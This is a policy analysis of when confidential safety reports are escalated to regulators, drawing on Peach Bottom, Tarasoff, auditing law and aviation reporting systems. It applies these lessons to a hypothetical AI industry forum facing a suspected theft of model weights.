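A utility can report only what its managers know and are willing to acknowledge. For three years, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) told managers at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about problems that they did not fix.

The Philadelphia Electric Company ran the plant. On January 11, 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter to the chairman of a special committee of the company's board. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC. Pate had INPO's reputation to defend, but Austin conceded in his covering letter that the company had responded inadequately and that senior management was responsible.

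In December 1984 an INPO team found clear evidence of declining performance. Supervisors were unwilling to confront or correct their staff, and the plant's managers believed headquarters might overrule them if they took strong action. INPO told the chief executive. It returned in December 1985, earlier than usual, and gave the plant a 5, INPO's lowest rating. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low". By May 1986 INPO had raised its concerns with him at least six times in meetings and letters, once because management had reacted defensively to the previous meeting.

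The NRC had meanwhile reached a similar view on its own. In June 1986 it sent the company an assessment of the plant covering April 1985 to January 1986. In it, the NRC criticized the lack of effective management and managers' "defensive attitude", and reported "sloppy work practices and a sense of complacency". The agency's top staff official then wrote to the chief executive, expressing personal concern and asking for a meeting, which took place in August. In November the NRC's chairman met the chief executive privately. Austin adds that the company had already drawn up an improvement program in 1985, partly in response to the NRC.

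INPO inspected the plant again in October 1986, saw some improvement and raised the rating to 4. On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after receiving reports that operators slept on shift. The reports came from six General Electric engineers whom the company had hired in late 1986 to make the operators more professional. The engineers had told the company's managers first, without success.

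Pate's chronology records no warning from INPO to the NRC before the shutdown. The NRC knew that the plant's management was failing, though, and Pate's letter gives no sign that INPO knew about the sleeping before the NRC did, so the case was not simple concealment. Visiting experts could see poor supervision in the control room, but only people who worked the shifts found out how bad it was.

An escalation rule that required INPO to report every plant with its lowest rating would have helped only slightly at Peach Bottom. The NRC would have heard about the plant in January 1986, about five months before it issued its own assessment. The rule would have been easy to apply, and a second opinion might have made the agency act sooner. But the NRC was already examining the same months of operation, and by November the better rating would have suggested that the danger was receding. For that small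 gain, INPO would have turned its most useful private signal to utilities into a notice to their regulator.

After the shutdown, INPO took its concerns past the company's managers to the board. In August 1987 Pate told the board's special committee, at its request, that the company's basic approach to running nuclear plants had not changed and that any improvements were unlikely to last. In September INPO again gave Peach Bottom its lowest rating. That month the company's managers told the NRC's commissioners at a public meeting that the problems lay mainly at the plant and not at headquarters, but the NRC did not accept this.

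In December INPO asked for the company's internal investigation into the sleeping. The chief operating officer refused at first and agreed only when Pate insisted that a safety organization had a right to the facts. INPO's reviewer found about seven inches of interview records and no written analysis. According to at least one interviewee, everyone in the control room had been asleep on one occasion, and on others the room had fewer staff than the technical specifications required. In its earlier accounts to INPO, the company had made the problem sound less serious.

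In the January letter, Pate told the board committee that he was asking the chief executive to give or show it to the plant's co-owners, its property insurer and senior NRC officials, including the chairman. His reasons were the long history of recurring problems and the unacceptable conditions INPO had found on its latest visits. Austin sent the letter to the NRC 18 days later and commented that it raised "no new substantive issues".

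INPO had gone first to the company's managers, then to its board, and only then to the government, and it had the company deliver that last message. The delay was tolerable because the reactors had been off for more than nine months and the question was whether the company was fit to restart them. The same sequence would have been far too slow for a plant in immediate danger, and it would be far too slow for an AI model that a thief might copy tomorrow.

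Pate's list also included Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer the utilities sponsored. It already received INPO's evaluations because it had made Philadelphia Electric authorize this as a condition of coverage. According to GAO, the insurer still received the reports in 1991, while the NRC could read them but did not get copies. Utilities evidently tolerated disclosure to a body that could charge them more or refuse to insure them, but were much warier of disclosure to one that could penalize them.

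### The case against INPO's secrecy

Around 1990, citizens' groups obtained INPO's reports on the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, which had been seeking a license to run at full power. Retire Nine Mile One, a coalition opposed to a New York plant, wrote that the reports contained "a litany of problems never before documented". It said that many of the problems affected crucial safety systems, and that the company admitted it would fix these only after full-power operation had begun.

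The coalition made these claims in an April 1990 letter to D'Amato, who forwarded it to the NRC. It argued that the NRC had handed part of its job to INPO, so INPO should publish its reports as the NRC would have to. It wanted the NRC to obtain and publish every INPO report on the utility that ran Nine Mile One, a plant the coalition was campaigning to close. That campaign gave it reason to interpret the Seabrook reports as unfavorably as possible. INPO's standards also exceed the legal ones, so a problem missing from the public record was not necessarily a violation.

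A House subcommittee took up the complaint that the NRC had licensed Seabrook without reviewing certain INPO reports. The NRC replied that it did not need to review every INPO document, because utilities already had to report significant violations and safety deficiencies. The reply described the law fairly but assumed that utilities would comply. The NRC had less reason than most to assume this, because three years earlier it had learned about Peach Bottom's operators from contractors.

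When a utility applied for an operating license, the NRC's licensing board generally considered only the issues that opponents had raised, and the utility had to disclose an INPO finding to the board only if it was relevant to one of those issues. Opponents could hardly raise a problem that appeared only in INPO's reports, which they were not allowed to see. NRC staff reviewed other safety issues separately, but they did not routinely use INPO's reports.

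In August 1990 the NRC began requiring its inspectors to read every INPO evaluation of their plant promptly, compare it with the agency's own findings, and check that the utility had reported the significant safety issues INPO had identified. If a report raised a question that could substantially affect safety in the near future, the NRC could ask the utility what it had done in response. Inspectors still could not take the reports away, copy them for colleagues or base regulatory action on them.

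This is a clever compromise. The utility must still do the reporting, and the NRC inspector uses INPO's evaluation to check whether it has. INPO does not have to accuse a member or judge whether a danger is grave enough to mention. The NRC cannot base a case directly on INPO's report, but it can do its own investigation of the plant. The weakness is that the inspector sees only what INPO chose to write down.

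INPO told GAO that if its reports circulated more widely, utilities would cooperate less and their staff would speak less openly to evaluators. It also argued that a company that had to answer to the public for each criticism would become defensive and might aim only to meet the legal minimum. An internal INPO memorandum, which the coalition quoted, warned that "public and/or political pressure" might push the NRC to use evaluations for regulatory action. By then, a federal court had accepted a related argument and let the NRC withhold some INPO reports from the public.

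These are mostly arguments against publication, and they have less force against letting a regulator read in private, which INPO itself had agreed to by 1988. Secrecy also did not keep Philadelphia Electric from becoming defensive, since its managers resisted criticism for years in meetings that no outsider attended. The worry about candor is more plausible. For a technician to admit to an evaluator that he faked a test, he needs to believe that the admission will not appear in the newspaper or in an enforcement file.

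An AI forum could copy the reading arrangement by letting a few officials read its members' warnings on its premises, without taking copies or basing penalties on them. The government would then learn of the grid result without anyone at the forum having to decide that a catastrophe was imminent. But the NRC's inspectors work at the plants and can check for themselves whether a pump runs. An official who read about the grid model would need a comparable way to examine it, and American law does not yet provide for government inspectors stationed inside AI companies.

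## Duty, permission and warning the contributor first

No rule set out when INPO had to take its doubts about Peach Bottom to the company's board, or when the government had to be told. American lawyers, therapists and auditors also learn of dangers in confidence, but their rules are more definite. A lawyer may disclose a threat to life but doesn't have to. In most states, a therapist must act on one. An auditor who discovers an illegal act reports it to the company's managers, then to its board, and to the regulator only if the company doesn't do so itself.

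### Lawyers may disclose

The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.6*, a model for states' own rules for lawyers, generally forbids a lawyer to reveal information about a client's case without the client's consent. Under paragraph (b)(1), however, a lawyer may reveal information if the lawyer reasonably believes this is necessary to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm".

The danger does not have to come from a crime. The lawyer needs a reasonable belief, not proof, but may reveal only as much as is needed to prevent the harm. The paragraph does not specify a recipient or a deadline, so the lawyer chooses whom to tell and when.

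The association's official comment, quoted by the Oregon State Bar, gives the example of a client who has accidentally discharged toxic waste into a town's water supply. The lawyer may tell the authorities if there is "a present and substantial risk" that someone who drinks the water will contract a life-threatening or debilitating disease, and if telling them is necessary to remove the threat or reduce the number of victims. "Reasonably certain" is therefore a lower standard than it sounds, which would help an AI custodian because it can rarely know what a thief will do with a model.

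Until August 2001 the harm also had to be imminent. FindLaw's *Debate Over an ABA Legal Ethics Rule*, written that month, gives the example of a lawyer whose client has dumped plutonium that may take years to poison anyone. Under the old wording the lawyer had to keep quiet because the deaths were not imminent. A custodian whose rule covers only imminent catastrophes could likewise have to keep quiet about one that is years away.

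The comments in the Kansas Courts' *1.6 Client-Lawyer Relationship* advise a lawyer to try to dissuade a client from a planned crime where practical. They add that a decision not to disclose the plan "does not violate this Rule", so two Kansas lawyers with identical facts could make opposite choices without either facing discipline.

Every state has some form of the exception, according to Flatt's *Disclosing the Danger*, but some have turned the permission into a duty. Under the North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* (2016), a lawyer "is required to reveal" what is necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. Illinois also requires disclosure, whereas the national model leaves the decision to the lawyer. In the Illinois State Bar Association's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion* on the Illinois rule, a lawyer asks whether he must tell a court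 about his client's heroin use to protect the client's life.

Disclosure can also harm the client more than the lawyer intended. California lets lawyers disclose information to prevent a criminal act likely to cause death or substantial bodily harm. But a lawyer who does so may later have to testify against the client at trial, according to the Contra Costa County Bar Association's *My Client has Threatened to Injure Somebody*. An AI custodian who is permitted but not required to report would face a similar problem, because permission to report doesn't restrict what prosecutors do with the information.

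### Therapists must protect the victim

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist at a University of California hospital in Berkeley that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify. The psychologist, Lawrence Moore, wrote to the campus police asking them to help commit Poddar to a mental hospital. The police detained Poddar, decided he was rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then asked the police to return the letter, ordered Moore's notes destroyed, and stopped any further attempt to commit Poddar. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and Poddar killed her on October 27.

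Her parents gave this account when they sued. The case reached the Supreme Court of California before trial, so the court had to decide only whether such facts could make the therapists liable. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the majority held that they could. A therapist who determines that a patient presents a serious danger of violence, or who should have determined it by the standards of the profession, must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that may mean warning the victim, notifying the police or taking some other step.

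Moore had notified the police, but the court held that the therapists might still have failed in their duty, because they knew Poddar was free and dangerous and did not warn Tarasoff or anyone likely to alert her. If an AI custodian had the same duty, a report to a government might not be enough when the government did nothing and the people in danger could have protected themselves.

The therapists argued that their profession cannot predict violence reliably, and psychiatrists' organizations added that therapists' predictions are wrong more often than right. The majority replied that it expected only ordinary professional skill. It also distinguished a warning from confinement, because a mistaken warning does a patient much less harm than locking him up. A therapist can therefore give a warning on weaker evidence. The majority called the risk of unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price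 to pay" for the lives they might save. The same reasoning supports NASA's early hazard bulletins, but it depends on a mistaken warning doing little harm. A mistaken warning about an AI company could do a lot of harm if the recipient has the power to block a product.

The majority said that patients carry out few of their threats and that therapists should not routinely reveal them. But confidentiality must give way when disclosure is necessary to avert danger: "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." Even then, therapists should disclose only what is necessary, and do so discreetly. The majority dismissed as speculative the prediction that violent people would avoid therapy.

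Justice Mosk agreed that the parents could sue, but only because the therapists had allegedly predicted the killing. He objected to holding a therapist liable for a danger that others in the profession "should have" foreseen, and said this would lead into "the wonderland of clairvoyance".

Justice Clark, dissenting, argued that confidentiality encourages people to seek treatment and to speak openly once there, and that treatment works because the patient trusts the therapist. Few patients become violent but a huge number make threats, so he thought a duty to warn would damage the treatment of many people in order to catch a few. Some of those people would then become violent because their treatment had failed, and Clark was certain that violence would increase overall. He had evidence that psychiatrists predict violence badly, but no measurement of the effect he feared. Researchers have since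 tried to measure it.

Clark's concern about trust applies less strongly to AI. Trusting a therapist may help to calm a violent patient, but a dangerous model does not become safe because its developer trusts an industry forum. Still, a forum that loses a developer's trust also loses its best chance of persuading that developer to delay a release.

According to a 2012 review cited in *The Tarasoff Rule* (Johnson, Persad and Sisti, 2014), 33 US states required therapists, by statute or court ruling, to warn or protect potential victims. Another 11 allowed therapists to break confidentiality but did not require it, and six offered no guidance. New York had a permissive law until January 2013, when it adopted a mandatory one. The new law protects therapists who fail to report if they acted in good faith, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures.

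California itself narrowed the duty. Under the statute in force in 2026, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026), a therapist can be liable for failing to predict or prevent violence only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist who makes reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police is protected from liability. The statute is narrower than Mosk's position, because even a therapist who actually predicts violence is not liable unless the patient has made a threat.

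Therapists still have to judge how near the danger is. Johnson and colleagues found that most states require an imminent threat, but commentators define "imminent" as anything from a few days to several months. *Defining the Legal Boundaries of Psychiatric Confidentiality* (Balen, Silverstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent case in which a man said he would "kill his mechanic" days before he entered a psychiatric hospital. Police had confiscated a loaded gun found near him. He told the staff he had spoken in anger, and he did not repeat the threat. The staff concluded that the threat was not imminent and lacked a workable plan, and they kept it confidential. The account ends with his discharge, so it doesn't show whether they were right.

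### Auditors go to the company first

Auditors see confidential records when they check the accounts of publicly traded companies. In December 1995 Congress added section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *§ 78j–1*, sets a procedure for auditors to follow when they learn that a company may have broken any law or regulation. The regulator is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

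| Who acts | What they must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Determine whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and how it could affect the accounts | None stated |
| Auditor | Inform the appropriate managers and make sure the board's audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential | As soon as practicable |
| Auditor | Report its conclusions to the board, if the company has not dealt with a serious act | As soon as practicable |
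| Company | Notify the SEC that the board has received this report, and send the auditor a copy of the notice | One business day after the board receives the report |
| Auditor | If no copy of the notice arrives in time, send the SEC its own report | One business day after the company's deadline passes |

The auditor reports to the board only after reaching three conclusions. The first is that the illegal act has a material effect on the financial statements. The second is that senior managers have not taken timely and appropriate remedial action, and the board has not made them do so. The third is that this failure is serious enough that the auditor expects to resign or to depart from its standard report on the accounts.

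Suppose an auditor finds that a company has been bribing customs officials and recording the bribes as freight costs. The auditor tells the finance director and makes sure the audit committee knows. If the company stops the payments, corrects its accounts and disciplines the people responsible, the auditor may decide the remedy is adequate, and the SEC won't learn of the bribes through this process. If the company does nothing, the auditor reports to the board, and the SEC should know within two business days.

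Under the last step, an auditor that hears nothing from the company may resign, but it must still send the SEC its report by the same deadline.

No private party can hold the auditor liable for any finding, conclusion or statement in a report it makes under the final steps. An auditor that skipped the board and went directly to the SEC would not clearly have this protection. The SEC can fine an auditor that willfully fails to report, along with anyone else who caused the failure. Therapists had less certain protection in the early years. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* (Soulier, Maislen and Beck, 2010) mentions a psychiatrist who gave a *Tarasoff* warning and whom a court then held liable for breach of confidentiality.

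Auditors' reports to the SEC are rare. PolicyRisk's *SEC Reinstates Rule for Reporting Ignored Corporate Illegalities* says the agency estimated the additional reporting burden at five hours a year for all companies combined. The low estimate could mean that companies correct their illegal acts because they know a report to the SEC comes next, in which case the rule is working. It could also mean that auditors are reluctant to reach conclusions that would oblige them to report a paying client.

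### What each rule encourages a custodian to do

If custodians are permitted but not required to report, whoever pays them can pressure them to stay silent. The director of an industry forum who reports a member may lose that member's fees and perhaps the job, but breaks no rule by saying nothing. Lawyers face similar pressure, but most have other clients, whereas an AI forum with six members cannot easily afford to lose one. Over time the members may not need to object, because they can appoint directors who rarely see a reason to disclose.

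A duty to report gives the director a good answer to that pressure, namely that the law leaves no choice. But it also makes silence risky, so people report to protect themselves. Johnson and colleagues cite a survey in which 76% of psychologists chose the wrong description of their own state's law. Of those surveyed, 41% wrongly believed they should warn the victim and the police even when it seemed unlikely or uncertain that the patient would carry out the threat. The survey measured beliefs rather than warnings, but it supports Clark's prediction that therapists would warn when in doubt.

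Therapists' fear of liability seems exaggerated. In an analysis of 70 appeals from 1985 to 2006, which Johnson and colleagues also cite, mental health professionals won 46 and plaintiffs only six, and most of the rest went back to trial courts. The analysis does not include cases settled before trial. An AI custodian would probably worry at least as much as therapists do, because it would have no comparable body of decisions to reassure it. A good-faith defense like New York's might reduce the over-reporting.

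People can also respond to a strict duty by avoiding the knowledge that triggers it. NCSL reports a concern that therapists may be reluctant to treat potentially violent patients. A forum could similarly stop asking members for details of their most dangerous models. The *Tarasoff* majority's "should have determined" standard discourages such avoidance, because a therapist cannot escape liability by ignoring obvious signs. California's current statute has a clearer trigger but loses much of that advantage. A jury would find it hard to decide what a competent custodian of AI risk information should have noticed, because the profession has few settled standards.

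Section 10A deals with deliberate ignorance more directly by requiring every audit to include procedures designed to give reasonable assurance of detecting illegal acts that would directly and materially affect the accounts. An outside evaluator with access to a developer's systems could accept an equivalent duty to look for danger, but a forum that only receives messages would have few ways to look.

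Because the company pays the auditor's fees, an auditor who wants to keep the client can still accept a weak remedy as "appropriate". Reforms in 2002 put an audit committee in charge of appointing and paying the auditor. The committee is made up of board members who may take no fees from the company beyond their pay as directors. An AI forum could similarly have people with no ties to its members appoint its director and control its budget.

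### A suspected theft

Suppose the model that shut down a simulated power grid is still unreleased. On a Monday morning, its developer's security team tells the industry forum in confidence that a very large file left the company's network over the weekend for an unfamiliar server. The team thinks a backup program misfired, but asks whether other members have seen the server's address. Two members reply that someone using that address has tried to break into their systems. The file is about the size of the model's weights. By noon the forum's staff think someone has probably stolen the model, but the developer still blames the backup program and does not plan to tell anyone else.

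If the forum has a rule like the lawyers' permission, its director must first judge whether death or serious injury is reasonably certain. Nobody knows who has the file or what they want, but the toxic-waste example suggests that a present and substantial risk would be enough. The director urges the developer to report the theft and, if it refuses, may call the government that afternoon. The call should cover only what officials need, such as the developer's name, the server's address and the model's ability to attack a grid. The director may also wait for better evidence or do nothing. The developer cannot veto the call, but it can threaten to leave the forum and argue afterwards that the director's belief was unreasonable.

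Under a duty modeled on *Tarasoff*, the forum must act once its staff conclude that the danger is serious, or once competent staff would have. There is no fixed deadline, but a court would probably expect the forum to call officials on Monday. The forum might also have to warn grid operators, particularly if officials seem unlikely to. The staff weigh the developer's explanation as evidence, and if they reject it they must report the danger. If a blackout later kills people, their families can sue, and a jury will decide whether the forum took reasonable care. A duty modeled on California's current statute would not apply, because nobody has communicated a threat against an identifiable victim.

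Section 10A would not cover the theft either. The SEC describes it as dealing with "uncorrected illegal acts of the issuer", meaning the company's own violations. A forum could adopt the same procedure with serious danger as the trigger. On Monday its staff would tell the developer's senior managers and make sure the board's audit committee knew. If by Wednesday the managers had neither investigated the server nor changed any passwords, the forum would report to the board that afternoon. The company would then have until the end of Thursday to notify the government and send the forum a copy of the notice. If no copy arrived, the forum would have to send its own report on Friday.

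The developer can use Monday and Tuesday to persuade the forum that the file really was a backup. After the board receives the report, the developer can still give officials its own explanation, but it cannot stop them from learning of the forum's concern. If the forum had not reached its conclusion until Friday, the two deadlines would have fallen on the following Monday and Tuesday, because only business days count.

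### When to tell the government at the same time

A delay of several days is reasonable when a company has recorded bribes as freight costs, since the SEC can still punish the company and investors can still get corrected accounts. But a thief who has a model's weights can copy them to other servers within hours. By Friday, officials would have lost most of their chance to trace the file, and grid operators would have lost four days of preparation.

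Section 10A's test of remedial action also suits fraud better than theft. If the developer had fixed the flaw in its network on Tuesday and replaced every password, the forum could fairly have concluded that it had responded well. The government would then have heard nothing, even though the thief still had the model. For a theft, the forum would need to ask whether people outside the company were still in danger, not just whether the company had corrected its failings.

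Warning the contributor first is even worse when the contributor is the source of the danger. If an executive had sold the weights, Monday's call would give that person time to delete the logs. As far as the complaint shows, Moore's superior had no such motive, but his order to destroy the notes illustrates how easily an institution can lose evidence while deciding what to do. A developer that expected the government to block its model might also release it sooner if warned. A custodian can bypass dishonest managers by going to the audit committee, but that doesn't help if the board supports them.

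A custodian can warn the contributor first without waiting for it to act. Johnson and colleagues report that therapists who discussed a warning with the patient before giving it said the discussion had helped the relationship or made no difference, whereas warnings without one did harm. These were the therapists' own impressions, and they may have chosen to talk first with the patients who trusted them most. But these reports suggest that much of the benefit of going to the contributor first comes from being open about the disclosure, which takes minutes.

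In an emergency, the forum's director could call the developer at noon on Monday and the government a few minutes later. If the evidence pointed to the developer's own leaders, the director could call the government alone. The slower procedure would still apply to dangers that a developer has time to correct, such as weak security around a model that nobody has yet tried to steal. Someone at the forum would have to decide which procedure applied, which would restore some of the discretion that members might influence. The protection from lawsuits would also have to explicitly cover calling the government directly, or a cautious director would have a legal reason to wait until Friday.

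## Whether passing information on deters people from reporting

An industry forum that tells the government about a stolen model may receive fewer warnings afterwards. This would be a chilling effect, where people volunteer fewer reports because they fear the recipient will pass them on. Most objections to escalation rules depend on this effect, but few people have measured it.

The term covers several fears, which call for different remedies. The company with the grid model might fear punishment, such as a fine or an order to stop work on the model. It might fear publicity, because a newspaper story could bring lawsuits and scare off customers. It might fear that competitors will learn how capable its model is. Or it might not want officials to know about the model at all, because they will then ask questions and may press for new rules. Use restrictions can reduce the fear of punishment,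 and secrecy laws can reduce the fear of publicity. But if a company objects to the government knowing, no limit on use will fully reassure it, and the custodian will receive fewer reports under any escalation rule. Most of the evidence concerns the fear of punishment.

### Why half a million reports don't settle the question

NASA has received a huge number of pilots' reports while passing those about crimes and accidents to the authorities with names attached. This doesn't show whether those two exceptions deter pilots from reporting, because NASA has applied them from the start and there is no earlier period to compare. The FAA's own program had more exclusions the year before, but the switch to NASA changed both the recipient and the exclusions, so their effects can't be separated.

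NASA had received 558,000 reports by 2002. If the exceptions deterred one report in ten, it would have received about 620,000 without them, but nobody could have discovered that loss from the total. The waiver of penalties, which an AI forum can't offer, also attracts reports from pilots who want protection, and those reports could hide a loss caused by the exceptions.

A total can also stay steady while people change what they report. *Drawing the Line*, Hudson's paper on aviation reporting for the Dutch authorities, cites a 1990 study of a petrochemical company by Trommelen. The near misses that employees reported involved hardware and design more often than the company's actual accidents did, and organization or conflicting goals less often. The explanation offered was that employees reported what they thought someone would fix. If fear has a similar effect, a custodian could lose the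 ten most alarming reports out of a thousand and see the total fall by only 1%.

A better test would compare the number of reports before and after a rule change on a known date, and Denmark comes fairly close to allowing that comparison.

### Denmark before and after its secrecy law

In 1997 Danish journalists used the freedom of information act to make the aviation authority release its safety reports, then used them to expose airlines' failings. Christensen, a director at the authority, wrote in *Learning from Incidents* (2007) that airlines reproached the authority and the accident investigation board stopped giving it supplementary information. He also wrote that the authority received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996.

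This is the best evidence that disclosure deters reporting, because the journalists had obtained the reports themselves. But it concerns publicity, and the authority had a reason to blame the whole fall on the press because it wanted a secrecy law. Christensen also compares only two years, so we can't tell how much the number of reports normally varied. The people who filed reports in Denmark had never had legal protection from the press. They seem to have reacted when journalists used an existing legal power, so a custodian's first disclosure might do more damage than the rule that permits it.

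Parliament changed the law unanimously in 2001. From that August, pilots, controllers and other aviation staff had to report listed events within 72 hours. The authority could not disclose the reports, and prosecutors could not use them against the people who wrote them. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) adds that breaching confidentiality and failing to report both became offenses. The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, substance abuse or gross negligence.

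Reporting rose sharply, but the size of the increase depends on what one counts. The figures in the table come from Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003); GAIN Working Group E, an international group of airlines, unions and regulators; and Evaluatiecommissie Meldingplicht Voorvallen Burgerluchtvaart's *Van Registreren naar Regisseren* (2009), an official Dutch evaluation that also examined Denmark.

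| What people reported | Change after the law | Is the comparison fair? |
|---|---|---|
| All events, to the aviation authority | From about 1,000 a year to about 4,000 | No, because the law covered more kinds of event |
| Operational events in flight | Up by more than 75% | Roughly, but reporting had become compulsory |
| All events in air traffic control | From about 15 a year to 980 | No, because controllers had previously reported only one kind of event |
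| Aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow | From about 15 a year to 40–50 | Yes for the kind of event, but reporting had become compulsory |

The rise from 15 reports to 980 overstates the law's effect. Hudson explains that controllers had previously reported only losses of separation, meaning cases in which aircraft came too close together, whereas the 980 also include other events, such as radio failures and departures from procedure. Reports of lost separation roughly tripled, which is still a large increase.

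The main difficulty is that Denmark made reporting compulsory, confidential and free of punishment all at once. Controllers who now faced a fine for staying silent might have reported more even without any new protection. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, also briefed its controllers, introduced electronic reporting and hired investigators who replied to people who reported. Together these changes clearly worked, but the figures can't show how much of the increase came from the promise not to punish.

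Denmark still allowed some cases to reach prosecutors. In 2008, when the authority was receiving about 4,000 reports a year, it passed them 48 cases that fell outside the law's protection, for instance because they involved alcohol. The Dutch evaluation does not say how many of these cases began with a report. Reporting stayed high for years while this narrow route to prosecutors existed. This is encouraging for escalation rules, although members of a voluntary AI forum can stop reporting more easily than people who are required to report.

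### The Schiphol prosecution

On December 10, 1998, a Delta Air Lines jet was accelerating for take-off in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway ahead and stopped in time. A trainee controller had cleared the jet to take off, thinking the 747 had finished crossing. The trainee's coach was also working as the tower's supervisor, and an assistant controller, who had no ground-radar screen to check, had misjudged the 747's position.

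The Dutch air traffic control organization, LVNL, investigated and made 23 recommendations, all on matters such as equipment, staffing and communication. A prosecutor still charged the three controllers with endangering people or property. According to SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* (2022), a judge acquitted the assistant in 2001 and sentenced the other two to a fine of about $450 or 20 days in jail. In 2002 an appeal court found all three guilty but imposed no penalty.

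SKYbrary reports that incident reports from controllers fell by 50% over the years of the proceedings. A Flight International editorial gives the same figure and attributes it to the Dutch agency. LVNL (2024) writes that reports "tumbled" and calls this one of the few reported cases of its kind at an air traffic control organization.

These three accounts probably all rest on LVNL's own count, and none of them gives the number of reports in each year. Flight International says the fall came after the prosecution began in 2000, while LVNL says it came after the convictions in 2002. LVNL's improvements may have prevented some incidents, but they are unlikely to have halved the number. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, had seen no similar fall across the continent, which is consistent with a local cause, whether the prosecution or something else. Fear of punishment probably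 did reduce reporting at Schiphol, but the 50% figure is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests.

The case also differs from a custodian's disclosure. The prosecutor charged the controllers over an aborted take-off that two bodies had investigated, and none of the accounts mentions anyone breaching the confidentiality of a report. The Dutch evaluation committee later found that prosecutors had mostly acted on accidents and serious incidents, not on reports that the national reporting office had forwarded. It considered the prosecutions separate from the duty to report, but thought they still affected people's general willingness to report. A custodian could therefore keep its promises and still receive fewer reports because a prosecutor used evidence from elsewhere.

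In January 2007 the Netherlands widened the duty to report and added an escalation rule. The national office had to remove details that identified the reporter, but it also had to send prosecutors any report that suggested intent or gross negligence. Deciding what counts as gross negligence takes the kind of judgment that NASA avoids. The office still received about 8,000 reports in 2007 and 10,000 in 2008, far more than the aviation inspectorate had received before the law. Much of the increase came from the longer list of events that people had to report, so it doesn't show that the escalation rule deterred no one.

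The committee's interviews are more useful. In them, the committee found that people were very willing to report. The main threat to this willingness was that the office sent almost nothing useful back to the people who wrote reports, which discouraged them. Unease about prosecutors was a lesser threat. An AI custodian that worries only about what it tells the government could lose just as many reports by giving its contributors nothing in return.

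After a serious event, LVNL now tells the prosecutor directly and explains what happened, which is more than many custodians would dare to do. Prosecutors also meet the industry and the reporting office four times a year to discuss cases, including borderline ones. LVNL says that prosecutors have brought no case in civil commercial aviation for more than ten years, and that its controllers have an "excellent reporting culture". It was recommending its own practice to other organizations and gave no figures for reporting. If its description is right, though, controllers will tolerate a good deal of disclosure to a prosecutor who has shown restraint. The Dutch took many years to build that trust, and one prosecution might undo it.

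### Fear of the regulator and of competitors

Wei and Heim argue that people may trust a reporting system more when a body without regulatory power runs it, as NASA does. Denmark and Britain instead put their reporting offices inside their aviation regulators. Danish inspectors see reports from the airlines they oversee and use them to prepare inspections. They have the same legal duty of secrecy as everyone else in the authority who reads the reports.

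Britain's regulator received 6,000 reports in 1998 and 13,000 in 2007. It promised not to prosecute people for inadvertent breaches that it learned of only from a report, unless they had been grossly negligent. The consultants who worked with the Dutch committee examined both countries and recommended merging the Dutch reporting office into the inspectorate. They estimated that any deterrent effect would be negligible.

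The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Both countries required people to report, and the consultants had no figures from a period when the regulator could not see the reports. NASA's exceptions have the same problem. Both countries' experience does show that a regulator can receive thousands of reports a year if it limits what it does with them, so people are not always deterred just because the government will know. But it is hard to say whether a company would be as willing to report on an unreleased product as a pilot is to report a missed instruction.

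None of these episodes shows how much the fear of competitors alone deters reporting. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement should ease that fear, because recipients may use what they learn only for specified safety and security purposes. A contributor to an industry forum has also already told its rivals. Telling the government later adds a competitive risk only if officials leak the information, or if the custodian tells officials more than it told the other members. The fear matters more when the custodian is an outside evaluator, because its client may not have told any competitors.

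### A study of therapists and homicide

The most direct attempt to measure the harm from compulsory disclosure is *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards 2014), which estimates how the duty that *Tarasoff* imposed on therapists affected homicide. It relies on differences in which version of the duty states adopted and when. Its fixed-effects model looks at changes within each state, so permanent differences between states do not distort the result.

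Edwards found that mandatory duty-to-warn laws raised the homicide rate by 0.4, or 5%. Homicide rates are normally per 100,000 people a year, so this would mean about 40 more killings a year in a state of 10 million. The suggested explanation is that patients avoid treatment that would have prevented violence. Justice Clark predicted much the same in his *Tarasoff* dissent.

The effect is surprisingly large. If Edwards's explanation is right, the law in that state would have to keep dozens of people a year away from therapists who would have stopped them from killing someone. In the survey that Johnson and colleagues cite, most psychologists could not correctly describe their own state's law, so patients may not know enough about it to respond. But the law could affect patients who don't know about it if therapists explain the limits of confidentiality at the first appointment or turn violent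 patients away.

The main confounder is that states did not adopt these laws at random. A legislature might act after a notorious murder or while violence was rising for other reasons, such as a growing drug trade. A fixed-effects model removes lasting differences between states, but not a change in one state that coincides with its new law. Edwards reports that the result held in alternative versions of the model and passed falsification tests, which look for effects where the law should have none. That makes a coincidence less likely. But the study measures only killings, so it cannot confirm that the laws affected killings by making patients avoid treatment or tell their therapists less.

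The study gives good reason to take Clark's argument seriously, and to be more careful about requiring reports than about permitting them. But it is a poor basis for estimating how much an AI custodian would lose. A patient who avoids therapy may become more violent, while a company that stops confiding in a forum still has its own engineers and its own reasons to prevent a disaster.

### Six companies with lawyers

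A controller or patient usually decides alone whether to speak, perhaps while frightened and without legal advice, whereas an AI company decides through its managers and lawyers. The company also expects to deal with the same custodian, competitors and officials for years.

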